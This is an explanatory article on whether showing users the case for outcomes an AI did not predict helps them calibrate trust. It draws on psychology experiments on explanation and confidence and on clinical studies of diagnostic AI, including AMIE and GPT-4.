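# Showing users the case for outcomes an AI did not predict, as a way to calibrate their trust

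## What does it mean to explain an outcome the AI did not predict?

Many AI systems advise people but leave the decision to them, as when a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor accepts or rejects it. Designers often add an explanation, hoping it will help the doctor notice when the suggestion is wrong, but it usually covers only the outcome the program recommends. Some researchers have also tried showing the case for a different outcome, such as reasons to think that the patient has another disease, or that the answer to a question is B when the program chose A. They hope this will lead people to trust the program about as much as they should.

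In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online workers judge whether book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, with help from an AI classifier. For one review, the classifier recommended "positive", and the screen showed its confidence, 62.7%, under that button. The screen also highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and the most negative sentence in the colour of the "negative" button. The researchers had set the display to add the second highlight whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 88.9%. The recommendation was wrong, because the review opened with praise but ended negatively. A worker who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading there.

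Here "positive" is the *predicted outcome*, the answer the AI recommends for this case. The highlighted negative sentence is a *counter-argument*, meaning evidence or reasoning for an outcome the AI did not predict. The 62.7% is a *confidence score*, the AI's stated probability that its prediction is correct. Such a score is useful only if it is roughly accurate, meaning that about 63 of every 100 predictions scored near 62.7% are correct. Neural networks' scores are often inaccurate, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's scores before using them.

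In this version of the display, one of the researchers, not the classifier, picked both sentences by hand. In another version, software picked short phrases by *feature attribution*, which marks the parts of the input that pushed the model towards an outcome. Those highlights came from the classifier's behaviour, so one can assess their *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision good, whether or not those reasons played any part in making it. The hand-picked negative sentence justifies an answer that the classifier did not give.

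*Trust* is the worker's attitude towards the classifier, and *reliance* is what the worker does with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes trust as an expectation that the system will help when the situation is uncertain. Researchers commonly measure trust with a rating and reliance by counting decisions. For example, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, asked clinicians to rate a diagnostic program from 1 ("distrust completely") to 7 ("trust completely"), and separately counted how often they accepted its diagnoses. The two measures can differ. People sometimes follow a system they do not much trust because they have to, as Raees and Papangelis point out, and they sometimes put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

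### What a counter-argument is not

Several other kinds of explanation also mention an alternative outcome, and it is easy to take them for counter-arguments.

People who ask why something happened usually mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the *foil*, is what they expected instead. An answer is called a *contrastive explanation*. In Miller's example, a program that identifies insects and spiders labels a picture "spider", someone asks why it did not choose "beetle", and the reply is that the animal has eight legs where beetles have six. The reply mentions beetles only to rule them out. For the book review, a contrastive explanation might be that it is positive rather than negative because the praise at the start outweighs the complaint at the end. A counter-argument would argue for the foil, that the review is negative.

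The difference matters because a contrastive explanation gives people more reason to accept P, whether or not P is right. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on software agents that programmers describe using beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. The agent in that experiment was trustworthy, so more trust was welcome. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study with 121 people, some of whom saw an AI's loan recommendation together with the return it expected from each option. This amounts to a reason of the form "refuse, because lending would lose money". These participants tended to follow the recommendation more often than people who saw no such figures, especially when it was wrong.

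In their survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) imagine a user interrupting an explanation to ask "Sure, but why didn't you predict class C?" A designer could answer by explaining why the AI didn't choose C or by presenting the best case for C, but only the case for C is a counter-argument. Both answers require choosing a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with the prediction. A book review in this task has only one other label, but a picture could show almost anything. If the program labels a picture "indigo bunting", a blue bird, pointing to the colour helps a user who expected a chickadee but not one who expected denim trousers.

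A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Some writers also call the foil a counterfactual, but Miller uses "foil" for a different outcome and "counterfactual" for a different cause. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes contrastive explanations, which cover why the foil did not happen, from counterfactual ones, which cover what would have made it happen. For the book review, a counterfactual explanation might be that the classifier would have predicted "negative" without the opening sentence. This describes a hypothetical review, so it doesn't establish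 whether "positive" is the right label for the actual one, just as the £45,000 figure gives the applicant no grounds for thinking the refusal was mistaken.

When there are only two possible outcomes, evidence against the prediction is the same thing as a counter-argument, since whatever counts against "positive" counts for "negative". When there are more, evidence against the prediction may not support any particular alternative. Suppose that Miller's program, which classifies animals as spiders, beetles, bees or flies, labels an animal with no sting a bee. The missing sting is evidence against a bee, but it fits the other three equally well. A counter-argument has to make the case for one of them, for example that the animal is a fly because it has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no sting. Clinicians in a study by Bussone and colleagues wanted to see both the signs against a diagnosis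 and rival diagnoses, which the researchers treated as related but distinct requests.

A bare probability also covers the alternative, in a sense, since in a two-way choice 62.7% for "positive" leaves 37.3% for "negative". But a worker cannot check 37.3% against the review, whereas they can read the negative sentence and decide whether it outweighs the praise. Percentages can also be confusing. Four of the clinicians whom Bussone and colleagues observed made comments showing that they did not understand the program's certainty figure, and one wondered aloud whether a certainty of 19% meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. An argument without a number, however, doesn't show how likely the alternative is. Weld cites a psychological finding that simply explaining a proposition makes people think it more likely to be true, so a well-chosen sentence may make a remote possibility look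 like a serious one.

### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Bussone and colleagues call under-reliance "self-reliance", which is confusing because later researchers use nearly the same term for people who rightly stick to their own answer.

A person's overall accuracy does not show which of these mistakes they make. In an invented example, two users, Ana and Ben, use an AI that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right.

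| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user follows it (correct) | 78 | 64 |
| AI right, user rejects it (under-reliance) | 2 | 16 |
| AI wrong, user follows it (over-reliance) | 16 | 2 |
| AI wrong, user rejects it (correct) | 4 | 18 |
| **Correct decisions** | **82** | **82** |
| **Decisions that match the AI's answer** | **94** | **66** |

Ana accepts almost all of the AI's answers, including 16 of its 20 errors. Ben rejects 18 of the errors but also rejects 16 correct answers. Suppose that counter-arguments make both of them more likely to reject the AI's answers. Ana could avoid up to 16 mistakes this way, but Ben accepts only two wrong answers, so he would mostly reject more correct ones. Even Ana would do better only if her extra rejections included more wrong answers than right ones.

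Real users show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Two clinicians in the study by Bussone and colleagues each judged four of eight suggested diagnoses correctly. One accepted all eight, while the other accepted two wrong diagnoses and rejected two right ones.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is no more reliable, because the same rate of agreement can lead to very different accuracy. Jakubik and colleagues consider an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. With 12 loan applications, the AI is right on eight and the person follows eight of its recommendations. If the person follows the eight correct recommendations and rejects the four wrong ones, they get all 12 decisions right. If they follow all four wrong recommendations and only four of the correct ones, they get four decisions right, or 33.3%.

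*Trust calibration* means matching trust to how likely the AI is to be right, either on average or case by case. Matching it only on average does not help much. Suppose someone knows that the invented AI is right 80% of the time, and so follows it on 80 of 100 questions, picked at random. They can expect about 68 correct decisions, 64 from following right answers and 4 from rejecting wrong ones. Following the AI on every question would have given 80. To do better than 80, people need to doubt the AI more on the questions it gets wrong, and a counter-argument would have to raise their doubt on those questions.

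A person and an AI achieve *complementary performance* when they are more accurate together than either would be alone. Ana and Ben both beat the AI's 80, so if each would score, say, 75 unaided, both pairs meet this standard. The standard is demanding. In an earlier experiment on spotting fake reviews, cited by Bansal and colleagues, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0% by itself.

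Some researchers would say that the 94 matches in the table exaggerate Ana's reliance, since she would have given many of those answers without any AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly considers only the cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own, and defines the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

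*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly counts people as over-relying only if they start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. This excludes people who make the same mistake as the AI from the start. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's.

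These narrower measures are better evidence that the advice changed someone's mind, but they require the person to answer before seeing the advice. Researchers collected this initial answer in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Bansal and colleagues showed workers the recommendation from the start, so only the broader definitions, following a wrong AI and rejecting a right one, fit their data.

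### Two claims

Bussone and colleagues suggested that seeing rival diagnoses would help clinicians judge a program's advice. They left it to later work to study how this would affect people's understanding of the program and their trust in and reliance on it.

One idea is that counter-arguments help people understand the system. A usable standard from Weld is that people understand a model to the degree that they can predict how a change to its input would change its output. In the book review example, a worker who understands the classifier should be able to predict how the 62.7% would change if someone deleted the negative ending. They could hardly learn that from a sentence that a researcher picked by hand.

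The other claim is that counter-arguments help people trust the system appropriately. A test of this claim has to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because people who rate their trust lower or agree with the system less often may have become more like Ben without becoming more accurate. Either claim could be true without the other. A worker might learn nothing about how the classifier works and still label a review correctly, because the second highlight led them to read to the end.

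## Why might the case for another outcome change how far people trust a prediction?

People tend to become more confident that something is true after they have to explain why it might be, or imagine how it might come about, according to the experiments reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991). *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early example, in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and wrote down why the patient might later have committed suicide. They came to think the suicide more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

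In Koehler's account of the effect, people explaining a claim have to assume temporarily that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that supports it, interpret unclear evidence as support, and neglect other claims that might fit just as well. Any task that makes people treat a claim as true should therefore raise their confidence in it.

A program that diagnoses pneumonia might point to the patient's fever and cough. To follow this explanation, the doctor supposes that the patient has pneumonia and checks whether the symptoms fit. They do, so pneumonia seems more likely, even if the patient actually has influenza, which also causes fever and cough. An argument for influenza would lead the doctor to do the same for that disease. If each explanation makes its own diagnosis seem more likely, the second should undo some of the first one's effect.

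Hirt and Markman tested both halves of this argument in one experiment, which yielded usable answers from 307 students. The students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Each had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some explained why they might make worse ones, and a control group explained nothing. All the students rated the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no link. The control group averaged 8.24, compared with 10.12 for students who explained a positive link and 5.87 for those who explained a negative one. Other students explained one possibility and then a different one, and their averages ranged from 8.24 to 8.93, depending on the pair. The order of the explanations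 made no difference.

The second explanation returned students' ratings to roughly where they would have been with no explanation, rather than to 7, the rating that the records supported. If AI users respond in the same way, a counter-argument could undo the harm of a one-sided explanation, but a designer could avoid that harm just as well by leaving explanations out. To do better, the counter-argument would have to contain useful information about the case, such as a symptom that users had overlooked.

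### Reasons against one's own answer

People also talk themselves into a belief without anyone asking them to explain it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people who have chosen an answer mostly think of reasons it is right, and that this makes them overconfident. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. On ten questions, each person picked an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. On another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

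Without the list of reasons, people put their chance of being right at 72.0% on average, but 62.9% of their answers were correct, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. With the list, the figures were 69.7% and 66.9%, a gap of 2.8 points. Of the 6.3-point improvement, 2.3 points came from lower confidence and 4 from more correct answers, though the increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance.

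Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out which reasons had helped. They had 200 other volunteers choose an answer, write down one or two reasons, and then estimate the probability that they were right. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, which made no difference, presumably because they would have thought of one anyway. Another group wrote a reason against their choice, and this significantly improved their calibration. The average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and the proportion of those answers that were correct fell from 0.015 to 0.009. People found it difficult to write reasons against their choice, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 in this group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons.

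The third group wrote one reason on each side, which is the closest match to an AI display that argues for two answers. The researchers expected this to help too, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They noticed that the opposing reason often just qualified the supporting one. They tried again with 44 more people, who gave a reason for each answer before choosing, and again found no improvement. Two-sided reasons may still help. The calibration measure fell from 0.012 to 0.006 in the third group, the same drop as in the group that wrote only opposing reasons. An AI could also write an opposing argument that stands on its own, which these volunteers often failed to do.

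The first experiment points to a more serious problem for trust calibration. People also rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the answer they rejected (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write opposing reasons made people less confident in general, but that they still judged each question by the reasons for the answer they chose.

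If counter-arguments affect AI users in this way, they will lower trust in every prediction by about the same amount. This could help someone like Ana, the invented user who accepts nearly everything the AI recommends, but only by making her trust more accurate on average. It would not help her pick out the wrong predictions.

Extra effort does not seem to explain the benefits of writing reasons, because the group that wrote supporting reasons also had to make an effort and gained nothing from it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides further evidence against this explanation. In one experiment, people assessed new evidence on social issues, which they tend to read as favouring the view they already hold. In the other, they tested their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling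 them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. By the same logic, a program that warns "this diagnosis may be wrong" would help a doctor less than one that names another disease and gives reasons the patient might have it.

### Which alternatives make people reconsider

Koriat and colleagues' questions had only two possible answers, but a patient may have any of dozens of diseases. Hirt and Markman tested whether people have to consider the opposite outcome or whether another alternative would do. They recruited 115 baseball fans in 1993 and gave them information about the seven teams in one division of the American major leagues. Most of the fans explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these then explained why a different team might. All the fans estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

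| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45.3% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64.5% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and fans in the control group expected them to finish last or close to it. Explaining how the Marlins might win barely changed people's estimates for the Expos, but explaining how either of the more plausible rivals might win removed most or all of the effect of the first explanation.

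This result is the best reason in the psychological research to hope that counter-arguments will raise doubt mainly when a prediction is wrong. The alternatives to a clearly correct prediction are usually weak, like the Marlins, so an argument for one of them shouldn't reduce people's trust. If the prediction is wrong, at least one alternative is good, and an argument for it should make people hesitate. But this works only if people can tell a good alternative from a bad one. The fans knew that new teams usually lose, whereas someone who needs an AI's help with a diagnosis may not know which diseases are unlikely.

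In their predicted final standings, fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win did not rank that team any higher than the control group did. But they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, a team nobody had asked them to explain, about second on average, compared with 3.2 among fans who explained only an Expos win. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining one alternative led people to think of others. The Phillies had started the season well and went on to win the division.

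So an AI might not need to choose the right alternative. If it predicts pneumonia but also presents the case for influenza, the doctor may start to consider a blood clot in the lung, which would make the argument useful even if influenza is wrong too. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, about an invented football match, students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. This reduced their bias towards that team as well, although the facts they remembered still favoured it more than those the control group remembered. At least some of the benefit seems to come from interrupting people's first line of thought, whatever the second explanation contains.

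### When looking for more reasons backfires

Asking people for many reasons against a belief can weaken it less than asking for a few. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found this in a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen. In the study, 56 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Students asked for two thoughts put the other side's chances at 44.7% on average, compared with 24.1% for those asked for ten, who managed only 6.7 thoughts on average.

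A second experiment, with 79 students, asked what probability they would have given to the actual result if they had not known it.

| What the students knew and did | Average probability of the stated result |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew who won, had to list two thoughts | 54.3% |
| Knew who won, had to list ten thoughts | 68.0% |

Ten thoughts clearly made the bias worse. The small improvement from two thoughts could have been due to chance, so this experiment is better evidence that ten thoughts increase the bias than that two reduce it.

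Sanna and colleagues think that students who struggled to find ten ways for the other side to win took the difficulty as a sign that there were few. The median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7 for listing ten ways and 3 for listing two. Sanna and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Schwarz and others that supports this interpretation. People who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when they could blame their difficulty on distracting background music.

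Reading ten reasons on a screen may not backfire in the same way, because the reader does not have to think of them. But difficulty finding reasons can be informative, since people often struggle because few good reasons exist. Users would lose that clue if a program wrote an equally fluent case for every outcome.

### Reasons that someone else supplies

In nearly all of these studies, people came up with the reasons themselves, whereas an AI supplies them. In a partial exception, Lord and colleagues told some people directly to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both approaches worked.

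Tešić and Hahn (2023) found in five experiments, reported in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, that explanations from a source raised people's confidence in a claim and affected how reliable they thought the source was. In the last experiment, an explanation made more difference when the source was unreliable than when it was reliable. This is worrying for AI advice because an explanation would add the most confidence when the program is least reliable. A counter-argument could also change what people think of the program, but the direction is hard to guess. Some users might take it as a sign of honesty and others as a sign that the program can't determine the answer.

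People may find an explanation more persuasive when they are given it than when they have to think of it themselves. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on surprising events, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People found the event less surprising if they read a plausible explanation, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, than if they had to invent one. Giving users the case for another outcome might make it more persuasive for the same reason, but giving them an explanation of the AI's prediction might also make that competing case more persuasive.

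Munnich and colleagues' own results do not fit this neatly. They had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read about four psychological studies. Some read only what the researchers had done, some also read the result, and some read the result with an explanation of it. The explanations did not reliably make the results seem less surprising or more likely to hold up if someone repeated the study. However, everyone explained a different possible result just before giving these ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. They may be right, but they could not check because no group skipped this step.

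### Convincing people or educating them

Weld and Bansal apply some of this psychology to AI in their survey, which includes the example of a user asking "why didn't you predict class C?" They warn that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" will leave the user unsatisfied if it assumes the wrong foil, Q, and that the right foil depends partly on who is asking. For example, an ethicist checking whether a system is fair might want to compare its output with more complicated alternatives than a data scientist would. Most explanation software at the time avoided this problem because it handled only two-way choices, which have just one possible foil.

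Their solution is to let users ask follow-up questions, including the one about class C. In one example, a program correctly labels a picture "fish", but its explanation makes the user worry that it relied on the background. The user asks which training pictures influenced the answer, then removes the background and runs the program again. Letting users choose the foil fits the baseball results, since fans who picked the second team themselves lost their bias towards the Expos as fully as those who explained the Cardinals. But the fans had to pick a team, whereas a user who already believes the prediction may never ask about class C. The people who over-rely most could therefore never see counter-arguments that appear only on request.

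Weld and Bansal also think designers must decide whether an explanation should convince people to accept the program's conclusion or teach them what is most likely true. These aims can conflict, because people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more probable. A designer who only wanted agreement could exploit this by showing a simple, plausible explanation that is unlikely to be right. The effect Koehler described would help that designer, and it gets stronger when people see one fact after another explained in the same way, as they would with a program that uses the same format for every prediction.

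A designer could use a counter-argument to persuade people as well as to educate them. Fans who explained a Marlins win remained about as confident in their predictions for the Expos as those who had explained only an Expos win. A program that always set its prediction against a weak alternative might look balanced without making anyone doubt the prediction. Weld and Bansal's article is a survey and tests none of these ideas, so later experiments have to test whether "why not" explanations help users.

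In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) connect theories of how people make decisions with the kinds of explanation that software can produce. A doctor who decides quickly may settle on the wrong diagnosis and then look only for signs that confirm it. A program can try to counter this by explaining several outcomes instead of just the one it predicts. In a companion paper, *Why these Explanations?* (2019), the same four researchers argue that designers should choose explanations according to how users reason. They developed these ideas with medical decisions in mind. Clinicians had already asked for rival diagnoses in interviews with Bussone and colleagues.

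## What do clinicians ask for when they judge a computer's diagnosis?

Family doctors usually need more than four consultations to diagnose a balance disorder, so a program that suggested the right diagnosis early could save patients a lot of time. But doctors who need this help may struggle to notice when the program is wrong. Bussone and colleagues studied how explanations affect how much these doctors trust and rely on such a program, then interviewed them about what else they would want to know.

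The researchers wrote eight vignettes, each describing an invented patient's medical history, symptoms and results from four examinations. Participants received these facts on separate slips of paper, much as they would learn them during a consultation, and typed them into the program. The program displayed a suggested diagnosis, a certainty percentage and a list of facts supporting the diagnosis. The participants thought aloud while deciding whether to accept it.

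The researchers simulated the diagnostic system. They chose all eight diagnoses in advance and made four of them wrong, though each wrong diagnosis shared some symptoms or examination results with the right one. Half of the right diagnoses and half of the wrong ones came with a certainty above 75%, and the rest with a certainty below 30%, so the percentage did not indicate whether a diagnosis was right. Participants knew that the program could make mistakes and that it had a database, but nothing else about how it worked.

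In one of the vignettes that the program misdiagnosed, a 22-year-old student drank 65 units of alcohol a week and had tinnitus, vomiting and recent falls. The program suggested, with 81% certainty, that she had a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance.

A "comprehensive" version of the program listed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results as reasons for the diagnosis, while a "selective" version listed only the examination results. Neither version mentioned any other disease. The participants were seven doctors and a nurse according to the paper's text, but its results table lists only seven people. Four used the comprehensive version and three used the selective one. One of the seven completed only four vignettes, so there were 52 decisions in total.

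| | Comprehensive | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (over-reliance) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Correct diagnoses rejected (under-reliance) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Participants made 30 correct decisions in total, only five more than if they had accepted every suggestion. The two groups were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Bussone and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations encouraged over-reliance and less detailed ones encouraged under-reliance.

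Seven people are too few to establish this. The researchers call the study exploratory and ran no statistical tests. The person who completed only four vignettes was in the comprehensive group, happened to see three wrong diagnoses, and accepted all of them. Without that person, the comprehensive group accepted 8 of 12 wrong diagnoses, one more than the selective group. Three of the seven participants accepted everything they saw, two in the comprehensive group and one in the selective group, so the difference could easily come from who ended up in which group.

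The participants' comments are better evidence that the longer explanations were persuasive. One comprehensive user accepted a diagnosis because "the system knows more than me". Another believed that an algorithm was applying the latest medical research, although the program had only repeated facts the participant had just typed in. Three of the four comprehensive users trusted the program more after using it, compared with one of the three selective users. Two selective users complained that the program ignored the patient's history or symptoms, which they would have considered themselves.

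The certainty percentage made less difference. Participants accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses with high certainty and 18 of the 26 with low certainty.

### Signs against the diagnosis, and rivals to it

The interviews and comments showed that participants wanted four kinds of information. One was a better explanation of the program's confidence, including how likely it rated the other possible diseases. A participant couldn't understand why the certainty was so low if the program gave only one diagnosis.

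Four participants also wanted a description of the suggested disease, such as its risk factors, usual symptoms or a typical patient, so they could check for themselves whether it fit the case. One vaguely remembered that a vestibular schwannoma tends to affect one side, and said knowing this would have helped. This participant accepted the tumour diagnosis anyway, along with the other seven suggestions.

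Others asked for more detailed reasoning, including how much each finding had counted, how the disease would produce the symptoms, and which signs pointed against the diagnosis. One explained that doctors look for negatives as well as positives, and would accept a diagnosis only after seeing strong negatives.

Finally, participants wanted a *differential diagnosis*, a set of rival diseases that a doctor considers and tries to rule out. They wanted this in about a quarter of the 52 suggestions, often because they were unsure of the diagnosis themselves.

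Only some of these requests for rival diseases were requests for counter-arguments. One participant imagined the program naming its second choice, listing the signs that fitted it, and then citing a normal test result as evidence against it, which is closer to a contrastive explanation. Another participant liked seeing rivals because they prompt a doctor to think that one of them "might be a possibility". For the student with the supposed tumour, a program could give a contrastive explanation that rejects drinking as the cause because it did not explain her tinnitus, or it could give a counter-argument that drinking might well have caused her falls and vomiting, and leave the doctor to decide.

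Participants wanted to see rival diagnoses mostly when they were already unsure. One participant said they would never have thought of the program's diagnosis but had reconsidered because the program suggested it. That participant accepted all eight diagnoses and might never have asked to see a rival.

Bussone and colleagues call a differential diagnosis a necessary part of any program that helps clinicians assess a suggestion. But they didn't test one, or any display of signs against a diagnosis. Their study shows that clinicians asked for counter-arguments, but not that counter-arguments would have helped. The participants may have been wrong about what they needed, since they trusted the comprehensive version more but didn't make better decisions with it.

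*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) gives another reason to be careful about what clinicians say they want. When participants wrote their own explanations of a diagnosis, they often mentioned that they had excluded other diseases, but experts gave these explanations low scores. In one example, the writer called a seizure typical and added that there were no signs of other diagnoses. The explanation doesn't name any other diagnosis or give evidence against one, so a reader has nothing to check.

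### Explanations that leave out the rivals

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, later compared other explanation formats by giving clinical scenarios to 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support programs. According to a summary by King's College London, the program's recommendations were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and came with either no explanation or one of four kinds: local explanations of the individual case, global explanations of how the program worked in general, example-based explanations that used other cases, and counterfactual explanations. None of the four made a case for a different diagnosis. Practitioners found two of the kinds easier to understand, but Naiseh and colleagues warn that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance.

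In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) had 28 clinicians judge breast scans with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. At one stage, the AI showed alternative diagnoses, but only as probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumour and a malignant tumour. Later stages added the tumour's location. More explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy. Because all the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, the effects of explanation are hard to separate from those of practice or tiredness.

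### Longer lists and better choices

Language models can easily produce a whole differential diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps doctors. The study used AMIE, a Google model adapted for medical reasoning, and 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two of the study's twenty doctors read each case, and each listed up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other standard resources, while the other could also use AMIE.

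These doctors could see AMIE's reasons as well as its list of diagnoses. In their 2023 preprint, McDuff and colleagues report suggesting that doctors first ask AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses "and why". Doctors could then ask whatever they liked. But AMIE's answers averaged 238 words, which leaves little room to argue for ten diagnoses.

| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list |
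|---|---|---|
| Doctors before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors using AMIE were 7.3 percentage points more likely than those using search to include the correct diagnosis in their list, but only 0.9 points more likely to put it first. AMIE seems to have helped them think of more diseases but not helped them much to choose between them. Part of the larger gain may reflect longer lists, since doctors named 7.6 diseases on average with AMIE and 6.9 with search. A longer list can still be useful if it leads a doctor to order the right test. But someone who has to accept or reject a single diagnosis needs to know which disease is most likely, and AMIE alone put the correct diagnosis first more often than doctors using it did. McDuff and colleagues did not examine how much doctors trusted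 the model.

A chatbot does not necessarily help doctors weigh the evidence on both sides. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on up to six vignettes, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. Graders gave credit for the factors doctors cited for and against their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors with the model could have asked it for the case against their first diagnosis, but it did not present one by default.

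### When the first item on the list is wrong

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared a differential diagnosis with other kinds of explanation. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses in order, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

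| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4's first answer was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's first answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy significantly. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis.

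This counts against the idea that seeing alternatives makes doctors more sceptical. The first of the five diagnoses was wrong for seven patients, and for three of these the right one appeared further down the list. Yet radiologists who saw the list were the most likely to give its wrong first diagnosis as their own answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diseases that are not on it. Hirt and Markman found the opposite in their study of baseball fans, who began to consider other teams after explaining how one rival might win. But the fans had to construct an explanation for a single rival, whereas the radiologists were given a list of five diagnoses to read.

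The list was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4 made more mistakes in that format. Spitzer and colleagues reanalysed only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. For these patients, radiologists were 95.8% accurate with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with one diagnosis and 77.6% without help. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis of all the patients that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. So the list may well be a worse format, but GPT-4's extra mistakes probably explain some of the list's poor result.

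It is also unclear how much of an argument the radiologists saw for each disease. Spitzer and colleagues first say the list gave a short justification for every diagnosis, but later blame its poor performance on the lack of explicit reasoning. The lists averaged 209 words, or about 42 per diagnosis, so they probably contained some reasons. Even so, the case for each of the five diseases was brief and the ranking already favoured one of them, so a full argument for one strong alternative might have a different effect.

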